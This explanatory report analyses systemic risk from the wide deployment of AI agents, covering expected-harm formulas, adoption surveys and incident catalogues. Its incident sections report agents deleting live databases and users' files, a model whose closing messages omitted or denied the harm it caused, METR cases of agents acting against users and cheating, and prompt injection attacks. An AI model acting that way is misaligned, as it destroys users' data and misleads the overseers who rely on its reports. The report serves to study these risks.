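# Systemic Risk from the Wide Deployment of Autonomous AI Agents

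## What systemic risk from AI agents means

Systemic risk from AI agents is the risk that agents acting for many firms fail together, or pass failures on to one another, until a service that other people rely on stops working properly. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as shell commands, payments or web forms. The idea of systemic risk comes from banking, where supervisors use it to mean the risk that a whole market stops functioning, as opposed to the risk from one careless lender. Most accidents with agents affect a single firm, as when an agent deletes the wrong folder and the firm's customers never hear of it. Accidents become systemic only when many firms suffer them at once, or when one accident sets off others.

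### What an agent is, and how much it may do

Suppose a shop owes a supplier $900. A chatbot can explain how to pay the invoice and draft the covering email, but the shopkeeper makes the payment and has a chance to spot a wrong account number first. An agent with access to the shop's bank account makes the payment itself, so the money would be gone before the shopkeeper could catch the error. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article about interrupting AI systems, makes the same distinction: an agent has direct access to tools, so it takes the action that a chatbot would only describe.

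Mohanty (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, finds no universally accepted definition of an AI agent. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, offer a usable test. The program must run in a loop in which the model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out with a tool, and the result goes back to the model, which plans again. Software that sends a model one question and stores the answer does not qualify. The loop lets an agent try another approach when one fails, but it also means an early mistake can affect every later step.

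The firm that installs an agent largely decides how much it may do without asking. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, divides this authority into parts, including autonomy and the set of actions open to the agent. Autonomy depends on how the firm configures the system. The coding agent Claude Code, for instance, can stop for permission before it acts or run through many steps from a single instruction. The set of possible actions depends on the agent's tools, so an agent cannot pay anyone unless it has a payment tool or a general tool, such as a web browser, that could do the same job. Authority can also vary within one product. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed systems, the same ChatGPT Agent window handles everything from answering a question to acting alone on the web, and users may not foresee which requests have real consequences.

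Breadth of deployment means how many firms and sectors use agents. It can grow without any change in authority, as when a thousand accountancy practices each install an agent that can only read files. The opposite happens when one bank lets its existing agent release payments without a clerk's approval. Statistics often fail to separate the two. Stein, for example, found that among public tools built on the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for connecting agents to outside software, those that change something (as opposed to reading or analysing it) rose from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026. This is evidence about authority rather than breadth, because the share would be the same whether ten firms or ten thousand were using the tools. It is also based on download counts, so it shows what people equipped their agents to do, and only indirectly what the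 agents did.

### Systemic risk, and why a large loss is something else

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, trace the concept of systemic risk to the 1930s, when the collapse of local banks set off other bank failures across the financial system. Economists formalized the concept in the 1980s and 1990s, and the 2008 crisis led lawmakers to write it into law. Kaufman and Scott, in one of the most cited definitions, refer to "breakdowns in an entire system" as opposed to breakdowns in single parts. Schwarcz, writing around the 2008 crisis, emphasized how one event triggers a series of losses along a chain of institutions or markets.

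The official definition is stricter. It comes from *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009), which the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board wrote for the G20 governments, and it sets two conditions. Some impairment of the financial system must disrupt financial services, and the disruption must be capable of seriously damaging the rest of the economy. A crash in the price of an asset does not qualify on its own, however much wealth it destroys, but it does if it weakens banks so much that they cut lending.

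If a brokerage's trading agent loses $500 million, the loss is very large, but the financial system still works as long as clients can move to another broker the next morning. A failure at a small company that processes card payments for several thousand shops could do wider damage. If its agent corrupts the transaction records and none of the shops can take cards for a week, the failure is much closer to systemic, even though the company's own loss might be modest. The three criteria in the 2009 guidance explain why: the size of the service, whether anyone else can provide it, and how closely its provider is connected to others. The guidance adds that firms too small to matter individually can matter as a group if they get into distress at the same time. This applies directly to agents because thousands of ordinary firms may be using similar ones.

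Firms' incentives can also make the total risk too high, even when every firm acts sensibly in its own interest. Each firm weighs the risks of its agent against its own profits and has little reason to count the losses a failure would cause elsewhere.

The European Union's AI Act uses the term differently, applying it to the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Hacker and colleagues object to this measure because a smaller model embedded deep in critical infrastructure could escape the label, while a huge model that hardly anyone relies on would receive it. Their objection seems right for agents. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) broadens the term to cover any failure whose consequences could harm a large part of society, including slow damage such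 as political polarisation. The narrower financial sense covers only cases where many firms fail or lose a service together, so that the wider system stops working properly. An advantage of this definition is that one can say fairly definitely whether such a failure has happened.

### Expected harm from one agent

Banks have long estimated the average loss on a loan by multiplying three numbers: the chance that the borrower defaults, the share of the debt that the bank then fails to recover, and the amount outstanding. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, carry this over to agents:

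expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × reach

The probability of harm depends on how many steps the agent takes before anyone checks. If each of T steps has a chance h of going wrong, the chance of at least one harmful action is 1 − (1 − h)^T. Severity depends on how much damage the action does and how much of it somebody can undo. The recoverable share is the chance of noticing the damage in time multiplied by the chance of then undoing it. Reach, which some writers call the "blast radius", is the most harm the agent could do with the access it has. For a payment agent, it is the money the agent could send.

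A hypothetical firm's agent makes 1,000 supplier payments a year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of going badly wrong, so the chance of at least one harmful action in a year is just under 1%. The agent's reach is the $2 million in the account it can draw on. A harmful action typically sends out half the balance. The firm has a 75% chance of noticing in time and, if it does, an 80% chance of recovering the money, so it recovers 60% on average. It therefore loses 40% of the half sent out, or 20% of the balance. Expected harm is about 0.01 × 0.20 × $2,000,000 = $4,000 a year.

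The firm can change each factor. Capping the account at $1 million halves the figure, and letting the agent make 2,000 payments without review almost doubles it. Authority therefore affects the figure through the number of unreviewed steps and through reach. Breadth does not appear because the formula describes one agent. The formula also covers only one kind of harm at a time, so Nagaraj and Lee refuse to add leaked customer records to lost dollars. They argue that there is no defensible way to convert one into the other.

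Multiplying the separate averages of each factor tends to underestimate the expected loss, because the factors tend to worsen together. An attacker who takes over an agent makes harmful actions more likely, hides the evidence needed for recovery, and activates permissions the agent had never used. Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 customer-service sessions, 3% of which came under attack. In the attacked sessions, the chance of a financially harmful step rose from 0.4% to 18%, the recoverable share fell from 85% to 25%, and reach grew two and a half times. Multiplying the separate averages gave an expected loss of $838 per session, less than half the true average of $1,775.

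### How far to trust the monograph

Those dollar figures are inventions too, though more elaborate ones than mine about the supplier payments would be if anyone mistook them for data.

Sriram Nagaraj of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Seung Jung Lee of the Federal Reserve Board present their own views, not Federal Reserve policy, and mark the work, dated August 2026, as preliminary. They chose every parameter for illustration and describe their figures as "existence proofs of structure", not forecasts.

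Nagaraj and Lee check most of their theorems against simulations. These checks can reveal mistakes in the algebra, but not whether real agents behave as the model assumes. The results therefore describe how losses behave if a fault strikes many agents together in a given way. Nagaraj and Lee say they have not solved the problem of measuring how often real agents meet that condition.

The monograph's central policy claim is that only prevention built in beforehand, not monitoring or later repair, can remove the shared, irreversible part of the risk. For a single agent, the proof assumes that human or automated review never stops an irreversible action before it happens. Nagaraj and Lee concede that if review catches some of these actions, the result weakens and review can partly replace prevention. Many firms require a person to approve large transfers, so the assumption needs checking case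 by case.

The monograph's template is the model risk guidance that US bank regulators issued in 2011. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* reports that the regulators replaced that guidance in April 2026 and that the new version excludes agentic AI.

### The average year and the worst year

Suppose 100 firms each run the payment agent described above. Their total expected harm is 100 × $4,000, or $400,000 a year. This total is correct whether or not the failures are related, because expected values always add.

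Two groups of firms can have the same average failure rate but very different worst years. Suppose each of 100 firms has roughly a 1% chance of failing in a given year, so on average one fails each year. If the failures are independent, five or more firms fail in the same year only about once in three centuries. If all the failures have a single cause, then on average no firm fails in 99 years out of 100, and all 100 fail together in the remaining year. Only the second case threatens the system, and even careful estimates of each firm's expected harm would not reveal which case applies.

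A measure of bad years has to look past the average. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst cases, for example the worst 5% or the worst 1% of years. Here is an invented century of losses for a group of firms:

| Number of years | Loss in each of those years |
|---|---|
| 90 | None |
| 5 | $1 million |
| 3 | $4 million |
| 1 | $10 million |
| 1 | $30 million |

The average loss is $570,000 a year. The worst 5% of years are the last five, with total losses of $52 million, so expected shortfall at the 5% level is $10.4 million.

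An older measure, value at risk, is the loss that the group does not exceed in a given share of years. This group loses $1 million or less in 95 years out of 100, so its value at risk at that level is $1 million. If the $30 million loss in the table were $300 million, value at risk would stay the same, but expected shortfall would rise to $64.4 million. The banking rules that the BIS publishes define expected shortfall as the average of all potential losses beyond value at risk. Nagaraj and Lee prefer expected shortfall because it reflects the size of those losses. In their simulation of an agent with no safeguards, value at risk at the 99% level was about $17,000 and expected shortfall was about $166,000, because rare, irreversible transfers caused losses beyond the cut-off.

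They also simulated what happens when the number of agents grows. A single agent needed a buffer of $2,245 to cover its recoverable financial losses at the 99% level. With 256 agents that failed independently, the buffer fell to $153 per agent, since a bad year for one was usually an ordinary year for the rest. With 256 agents built on the same model, it fell only to $782 per agent. This buffer is larger because agents that share a model tend to fail together, though the ratio of about five to one depends on the chosen parameters.

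### What decides exposure

*AI and financial stability* (Danielsson, 2025) includes monoculture, coordination and speed among the main channels of systemic risk from AI in finance. Across the whole economy, exposure to systemic risk from agents depends on similar factors. Shared models and providers come first, because one fault in them can affect every firm that relies on them. Links between agents allow a failure at one firm to spread to others that did not have the fault. Agents that react in similar ways can all make the same trade or withdrawal, even without a fault or a direct link between them. The faster agents act, the more damage can build up before anyone notices, and human oversight determines whether the people who notice can stop it.

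## How many firms and sectors use agents

Most surveys of business AI count firms that use AI of any kind, and only a few ask about agents. The best figures on agents in 2026 come from *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the consultancy McKinsey. In it, 40% of respondents at large organisations and 22% at smaller ones said their organisation had taken agents beyond the pilot stage. Yet official statistics put the share of firms using any AI, including chatbots, at only about 20% in the United States and the European Union. Since a firm that uses agents is also using AI, the survey and the official statistics cannot describe the same population.

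### Four ways to measure breadth

The use of agents can be measured by counting the firms that use them, the sectors those firms belong to, the agents themselves, or the actions the agents take. If a hospital group uses an agent to order supplies and a rival group installs the same agent, the number of firms rises but the number of sectors does not. If the first group then lets its agent order for ten hospitals instead of one, only the number of actions rises. Counts of firms and sectors help to show how many parties a shared fault could reach, while the number of actions is more relevant to how often something goes wrong.

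Public data mainly cover firms. There are also figures by sector, but those for agents rest on small samples. Nobody publishes a total number of agents, partly because it is unclear what to count. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) treats any AI system with tools for taking actions as an agent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, could not reliably tell which of its customers' requests belonged together, so it instead counted tool calls, which are single uses of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message. Some agents also start helper agents for a single task, so a firm that reports 10,000 agents may have one program that it launched 10,000 times.

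Other measures give a rough picture of agent use. In a later analysis of its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic reports that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 interactive agents at the company worked six times as many hours as employees. Few firms resemble Anthropic, but a survey that counts firms using agents would have missed this growth, because it would have counted Anthropic as one firm throughout.

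### Surveys that ask about agents

In May and June 2026, Tinkoff and colleagues asked 1,719 people how far their organisations were using agents in each business function, such as IT or marketing. They defined agents as "AI systems based on foundation models that act in the real world" and can plan and carry out several steps on their own. The survey separates experimenting and piloting from scaling, the category closest to regular use. At organisations with annual revenue of $1 billion or more, the share scaling agents in at least one function rose from 27% in 2025 to 40% in 2026. At smaller organisations, it stayed at about 22%.

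Scaling agents in one function is a low threshold. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* lists much lower shares for single functions across all respondents: 12% in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. An organisation that scales agents typically does so in only a few of the eleven functions.

The sample also leans heavily towards big companies. Benaich (2026) reports in *AI adoption in 2026* that 36% of the respondents work at organisations with revenue above $1 billion. Benaich, who invests in AI companies, rightly warns against reading the survey as a count of all firms.

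In finance, the most relevant survey is the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). According to Retail Banker International, it found that more than 80% of financial firms use AI to some extent and 52% are experimenting with agentic AI. The 52% figure is a poor measure of exposure, because a bank that tests an agent on invented accounts cannot lose a customer's money and may never deploy the agent.

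The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that 75% of firms used AI. According to Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026), the survey's 2026 edition covers agentic AI and accepted responses until 31 July. Participation is voluntary, so firms can avoid reporting unfavourable information by not responding.

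Agents are more common among young technology companies. In *Jedes zweite Startup setzt selbstständige KI-Agenten ein* (2026), the German industry association Bitkom reports that 48% of start-ups in Germany use them. Adoption among ordinary firms was low in early 2025. In a UK government survey of 3,500 businesses at that time, 16% used AI, and agentic AI was the kind those firms used least, according to Technopolis Group, which helped conduct the research.

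### Firms that use AI of any kind

Official surveys have larger and more representative samples, but their headline question does not distinguish agents from chatbots. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports whether businesses used AI "in any business function" during the previous two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux et al., 2026) describes the survey's sample of about 1.2 million employers outside farming, each of which the Bureau contacts every 12 weeks for a year. When the Bureau added detailed AI questions in the winter of 2025–26, roughly 10% responded, or about 117,000 businesses. Even with that many responses, the results would be biased if firms interested in AI were more likely to reply.

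The main European figure for AI adoption comes from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, and covers enterprises with at least ten employees. It excludes finance (*Firm Size and Sector Gaps in Enterprise AI Adoption*, 2026), the sector where people worry most about systemic risk. National figures vary widely (Cyprus Mail, *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement*, 2025). Even in Austria, one of the leading countries, Statistik Austria (2026) found that 77% of the firms without AI had never considered it.

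*Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026) draws on 3,503 telephone interviews with a representative sample of UK businesses. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the share using AI doubled in a year.

| Place | Period | Share of firms using AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
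| United States | Late April to 3 May 2026 | 19.8% | U.S. Census Bureau |
| European Union | 2025 | 20% | Cyprus Mail |
| Denmark | 2025 | 42.0% | Cyprus Mail |
| Austria | 2025 | 30% | Statistik Austria |
| Germany | 2025 | 26.0% | *Firm Size and Sector Gaps in Enterprise AI Adoption* |
| Romania | 2025 | 5.2% | Cyprus Mail |
| United Kingdom | January to April 2026 | 32% | Ingham |

AI use varies with firm size about as much as it does with country. In the United States, 37% of firms with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with under 20% of those with four or fewer. In Germany, the share is 23% among firms with 10 to 49 employees and 57% among the largest firms. The Census Bureau found the highest rates in the information sector (39.7%) and in finance and insurance (33.9%), compared with around 14% in retail.

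The pace of growth varies by country and survey. The EU share rose from 13.5% in 2024 to 20% in 2025, while the US share stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", so some of the apparent US jump that winter comes from the switch to a broader question. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes this change in its charts.

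American firms have recently predicted their own AI use quite well. In late 2025, over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026, according to a government working paper summarised by TechInformed. Wider adoption does not necessarily mean that each firm uses AI more heavily. The UK's Office for National Statistics found that the average number of AI technologies per business using AI rose only from about 1.4 to 1.6 between September 2023 and June 2026.

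### Why the figures differ

Survey estimates differ most in the United States. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three surveys from late 2025. The Census Bureau found that about 18% of firms used AI, while in another survey about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work. The third, a survey of senior leaders, gave a much higher figure, which TechInformed reports as 78%, weighted by employment. TechInformed attributes much of the gap to firm size, because firms with 250 or more employees are 0.9% of US firms but provide 56.2% of jobs.

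Firm size explains only part of the gap between 18% and 78%. The working-paper version of *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* weights the Census Bureau's survey answers by employment, which raises the share using AI from 18% to 32%, or 14 of the 60 points. Most of the rest presumably comes from differences in who answers and what they count as "using AI". Executives may count even very light use. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms actively used AI, yet the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

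Estimates of AI use in UK finance depend heavily on which firms are surveyed. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a general business survey from early 2025, which found that 21% of firms in finance and real estate use AI, and the Bank of England and FCA survey, which put the figure at around 75%. The higher figure is older, so growth over time cannot explain the difference. The general survey groups estate agents with banks and includes many small firms, while the Bank of England and FCA survey covers only financial firms.

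Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence now finance sector’s ‘connective tissue’* reports a third, even higher figure for the same sector. Finastra, a company that sells software to banks, found that 99% of UK financial firms use AI. Finastra benefits if banks believe their competitors already use it. ISER's *Major jump in tech adoption* puts AI use at 54% of UK firms, compared with 32% in the government's survey. The 54% figure comes from a survey that the British Chambers of Commerce worked on with Atos, an IT company.

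McKinsey also has an interest, because it sells advice on AI. But Tinkoff and colleagues report that only 37% of respondents attribute any improvement in operating profit to AI, about the same as a year earlier, and that finding does little to help sell such advice. The makeup of the sample seems a bigger problem than this interest. A "smaller" organisation in the survey can have revenue of $900 million, which explains how 22% of smaller organisations can be scaling agents while only a fifth of US firms use any AI.

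Nearly nine in ten of McKinsey's respondents work at organisations that use AI, and slightly under three in ten, taking both size groups together, work at organisations that are scaling agents. If the same ratio of about one in three held for the 19.8% of US firms that use AI, roughly 6% of US firms would be scaling agents. This is a guess, because small firms may lag further behind on agents than on AI generally, and the true share could easily be half or double that.

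### Which tasks lead, and how much agents may do

Anthropic examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its public interface in late 2025 and early 2026. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce followed, each with no more than a few percent.

Anthropic's figures look much more lopsided than McKinsey's, in which IT, knowledge management and software engineering are almost level. McKinsey measures whether firms use agents, while Anthropic measures tool calls. A firm may use agents in both its helpdesk and its programming team, but the coding agent produces far more tool calls because it repeatedly edits and tests files. Anthropic acknowledges that its method overrepresents such work. Its data also cover only its own customers.

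Companies outside the software industry also do software work. Tinkoff and colleagues asked whether organisations had decided against buying a software product because they could build it themselves with coding agents. Overall, 32% had. The share was 39% in healthcare and 38% in energy and materials, close to the 41% in technology companies, though the healthcare figure comes from only 47 respondents. A hospital or power company may therefore depend on software built by agents well before it uses agents in patient care or turbine operation.

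Anthropic also used Claude to judge how much freedom the agents in its sample had. About 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Actions that looked irreversible, such as emailing a customer, made up only 0.8% of the total.

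These figures are somewhat reassuring, but half the sample is software work, where programmers normally keep earlier versions of their files and can undo changes. The share of irreversible actions would probably be higher if agents spent more of their time making payments. Even at the current rate, a firm whose agents made a million tool calls a month would take 8,000 irreversible actions in that month. Anthropic also cannot see whether a customer's staff check the work later or whether an apparent trade was only a test.

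By default, users of Claude Code must approve each action. New users let the agent run without any approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They had moved from approving each action in advance to intervening when something looked wrong.

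### Health, energy, government and payments

Data on agent use are weak for healthcare, energy and government, where a failure could cut off services that many people need. McKinsey's breakdown of agent use by industry includes 52 respondents from healthcare providers and insurers, so about five people changing their answer could raise the share scaling agents from 10% to 20%. The breakdown groups energy with materials, so the 177 respondents in that category reveal little about electricity companies. It has no category for government.

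Anthropic's sample shows what some agents are doing. Anthropic grouped similar tool calls, which Claude had rated for risk and autonomy on ten-point scales. The group that retrieved patients' medical records for users averaged 4.4 for risk, which was high for this sample, but only 3.2 for autonomy, which suggests the agents were mostly following explicit instructions. The cryptocurrency trading group averaged 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy, though Anthropic could not tell whether anyone had executed the trades.

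Within government, the Cambridge survey covered only financial regulators. Of the 130 surveyed, 48% were either still exploring AI or not engaged with it at all. Public bodies also seem slower to build software with agents. In McKinsey's survey, 17% of respondents in the public and social sector said their organisation had passed over a software purchase in favour of building with agents, about half the overall share. Payments have gone further, at least in the United Kingdom. *Agents of Change* (2026), a report by the technology trade body techUK, documents agents and other generative AI already in use in payments, fraud detection, insurance and capital markets. It describes individual deployments, so it shows that such systems exist but not how common they are.

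Agents are clearly in use in health and payments, but these sources don't show how fast they are spreading there. Anthropic expects them to move further into higher-stakes work, which is a reasonable forecast but not yet confirmed.

### The missing count of actions

No public count of agent actions by sector exists, although anyone estimating the risk needs this most. It would include the number of payments, medical orders and changes to live systems made by agents each quarter, how many were irreversible, and how many a person approved first. Model providers can count tool calls but often cannot see what their customers' systems do with them, and the customers, who know what happened, have little reason to publish it.

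Anthropic's study suggests that a company can measure how its agents' work is divided among fields without staff reading the underlying data, since its model sorted almost a million tool calls this way. But the results are percentages of one company's traffic, and calculating an incident rate requires the total amount of work agents do. Without that total, a doubling of reported incidents could mean that agents had become more dangerous or that they had done twice as much work.

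## How the number of incidents changes as deployment grows

If each action by an agent has the same small chance of causing harm, doubling the number of actions doubles the number of incidents, on average:

incidents = number of agent actions × harm rate per action

An incident here is an event in which an agent's action causes harm or achieves an attacker's goal. The payment agent described earlier would cause about one incident a century. If 10,000 firms each run the same agent, together they can expect about 100 incidents a year, although no single agent has become more dangerous.

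In practice the harm rate changes as agents spread, so incidents can grow faster or more slowly than use.

### What changes the harm rate

Better models, safeguards and experience tend to lower the rate of incidents. A newer model may detect a danger that an older one missed, and a firm that has lost data once has good reason to restrict what its agents can delete.

Harder tasks and wider access raise the incident rate, and firms that are happy with an agent tend to give it both. Later users may also be less expert than early ones, and few of them keep old versions of their files as programmers do. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, to organise a spouse's files and lost a folder of photographs. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* lists a case in which Claude deleted a year's worth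 of a Chicago law professor's lecture notes during a routine edit. The professor later recovered them.

The average incident rate can rise even while every kind of task gets safer, if agents take on a larger share of hard tasks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that simple actions cause one incident per million and hard actions cause ten. If one action in ten is hard, the average is 1.9 incidents per million actions. Better models then halve both rates, and firms respond by giving agents more hard work. If four actions in ten are now hard, the average rises to 2.3 per million.

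### Rebuilding real incidents

The most direct evidence on the harm rate comes from ROGUE-AI, in which Wang and colleagues rebuilt reported incidents offline and ran current models on them. In one incident, in July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. In the rebuilt version, a user asks the agent to fix a broken search in a demonstration program. The program's tests share a database with the live site, so an agent that runs the tests to check its work wipes 1,206 live records.

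Each rebuilt incident also needs a matched control, a second copy that lacks only the blamed cause. In the Replit control, the tests use a temporary database instead of the shared one. Current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. Results varied a lot between models, and GPT-5.6-luna, one of the five in the main experiment, never wiped the records in 60 repeated sessions.

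A program inspects the files afterwards to decide whether harm occurred, because agents' own reports are unreliable. In 77 of the 136 sessions in which Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm, its closing message omitted or denied the harm.

Wang and colleagues built 108 such tests from 96 incidents. The five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions that contained the hazard, and in at most 1% of control sessions. This is good evidence that the hazards blamed in the reports can produce the harm. In the main runs, at least one of the five models caused harm in 57 of the 108 tests (53%). Wang and colleagues also report reproducing 89% of the tests, but that figure includes later runs with older models or revised tests.

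Neither percentage is an accident rate for ordinary work, because every one of these sessions contained a trap. For ordinary work, the rate depends on two numbers:

harm rate per session = share of sessions with a hazard × chance of harm when there is one

If one working session in 10,000 contained a hazard like the shared database, and the agent caused harm in a quarter of those sessions, harm would occur once in 40,000 sessions. ROGUE-AI estimates how often agents cause harm when a hazard is present. Nobody has measured how often hazards are present, and wider deployment may change that rate more than the other, since each new firm has its own badly labelled folders and forgotten passwords.

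The surroundings also mattered more than the choice of model. Differences between the tests explained 75% of the variation in harm, and differences between the five models only 2%. The 2% figure probably understates how much progress in models can reduce harm, because older or weaker models caused harm in 23 of the tests that the five had passed. One of those tests recreated a mistaken transfer of $441,000 in cryptocurrency. Wang and colleagues also tried a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which caused harm in 12% of sessions on the 63 tests it could run, compared with 15% to 35% for the five on the same tests.

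Safeguards greatly reduced harm. The models caused harm in about 1% to 7% of sessions with defences taken from the incident reports or the vendors' own fixes, such as spending caps and separate passwords for live systems. No harm occurred when a simulated user had to confirm the agent's actions, but GPT-5.6-luna then finished only 7 of 27 tasks.

Warning agents about the danger reduced harm more than repeating the rules. On the tests the models had failed most often, a note describing the hazard and its consequence cut harm to 1 session in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Harm fell less for the other four models, from at least 85% of sessions without the note to as much as 62% with it. Restating the user's rule left harm at 67% to 80%. This suggests that many harmful actions happened because the agents did not understand what they were about to break.

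### What the public records count

The incidents behind these tests came from a larger catalogue. Wang and colleagues used AI agents to run six rounds of web searches, which found 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Other agents checked each incident against the most detailed source they could open. They confirmed 168 as recorded, corrected 76, found that the sources contradicted two, and could not confirm seven. Wang and colleagues then kept the 199 incidents in which the agent's own choice had caused the harm, leaving out those where the agent's owner was malicious or the vendor's own infrastructure had failed.

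Only 72 of the 199 cases caused harm in the real world. Another 89 are attacks that researchers demonstrated on products already on sale, 28 come from vendors' own evaluations, and 10 are attack campaigns described in threat reports. Of the 72 cases of real harm, 62 had no attacker. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads, accounts for only two of the 72, compared with 76 of the 89 demonstrations. Data loss was the most common real harm, with 32 cases.

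*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of sources, with 17 kinds including security advisories, court records and the press. Merging duplicates reduced 602 candidates to 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to early September 2026. Each record must have a source and a word-for-word quotation from it. Kumar and colleagues have a commercial interest in the subject because they work for a company that sells security products for agents, but they disclose this and publish strict rules. The main rule is to count realised harm, which a real party suffered, separately from harm that a researcher showed to be possible.

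Their main group contains the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action. Of these, 81 (24%) involved realised harm. That share mostly reflects who publishes the records. One security researcher's website supplies 75 of the 336, none of which involved realised harm, and leaving that site out raises the share to 31%. Leaving out the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

The two catalogues also differ in the share of harms that had no attacker. In the registry's main group, 34 of the 81 records with realised harm (42%) had no attacker, compared with 86% of the real-world harms in ROGUE-AI. Different inclusion rules probably explain much of the gap. Wang and colleagues exclude agents with malicious owners and put attack campaigns in a separate category, whereas the registry allows both. The claim that most real harm has no attacker therefore holds for agents doing honest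 work for their owners, but has less support for agents in general.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, is much narrower. It lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention, so it would not include an agent that deleted the wrong folder by mistake. Of these, 18 come from METR's own evaluations, 24 from public documents and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR chose the 18 from more than 100 cases of cheating because they were interesting. Five of the 44 involved steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review, but none involved an agent effectively disabling monitoring or erasing the logs.

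General AI incident databases are larger but contain little about agents. The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a non-profit, had reached incident number 1828 by mid-November 2026. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts the 148 entries added from May to July 2026 by theme, and only 11 fall under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. Most of the others concern topics such as scams, fake images, chatbots and robotaxis.

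The OECD's monitor listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards in November 2026. The monitor finds them automatically in news articles, and a hazard need not have harmed anyone. Recent entries include a forecast that AI will eliminate 800,000 German jobs over 15 years. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but the amount of AI news can grow for reasons unrelated to how much people use AI.

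### The sevenfold rise

ROGUE-AI is the only one of these records that gives comparable yearly counts for incidents with and without an attacker. The 2026 figures cover ten months, so the fair comparison is per month:

| Type of incident | 2025 | January to October 2026 | Per month, 2025 | Per month, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 13 | 77 | 1.1 | 7.7 |
| Attacker | 50 | 59 | 4.2 | 5.9 |
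| Total | 63 | 136 | 5.3 | 13.6 |

Incidents without an attacker rose about sevenfold, while those with an attacker rose by about 40%. If the number of agent actions also rose sevenfold, the rate of incidents without an attacker stayed the same per action. If actions rose tenfold, that rate fell by about 30%, and if they only tripled, it more than doubled.

The sevenfold figure is imprecise because the starting count was only 13 incidents. If incidents arrive independently, the true increase could be anywhere from about 4 to 13 times due to chance alone.

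It also includes incidents that did not happen to ordinary users. About 27 of the 90 incidents without an attacker came from vendors' own evaluations. If all 27 fell in 2026, the remaining incidents rose from 13 in 2025 to 50 in 2026, about a 4.6-fold increase in the monthly rate. If some fell in 2025, the increase was larger. These figures make no allowance for chance.

### Why the rise does not give a harm rate

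A public record contains only incidents that somebody noticed, disclosed and attributed to an agent. The count therefore depends on a third factor:

reported incidents = agent actions × harm rate × share of incidents that become public

If twice as many incidents become public, the record doubles even if the number of actual incidents stays the same. Interest in AI mishaps was already growing before agents became common. Booth (2026) reports in TIME that AI incidents of all kinds in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. The *AI Incident Roundup* for August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025) covers 101 new entries, and 148 were added from May to July 2026, again an increase of about 50%.

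Even those extra entries partly reflect where the editor looked. Fifteen of the 148 concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed fake videos around an election there and searched for earlier cases. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

If publicity for agent incidents also grew by half, dividing the 4.6-fold increase by 1.5 leaves about a threefold rise in real incidents. This correction is crude because interest in agents may well have grown faster than interest in AI generally. If it is roughly right, the harm rate fell as long as agent actions more than tripled. That seems plausible given the spread of coding agents, but no public figure confirms it.

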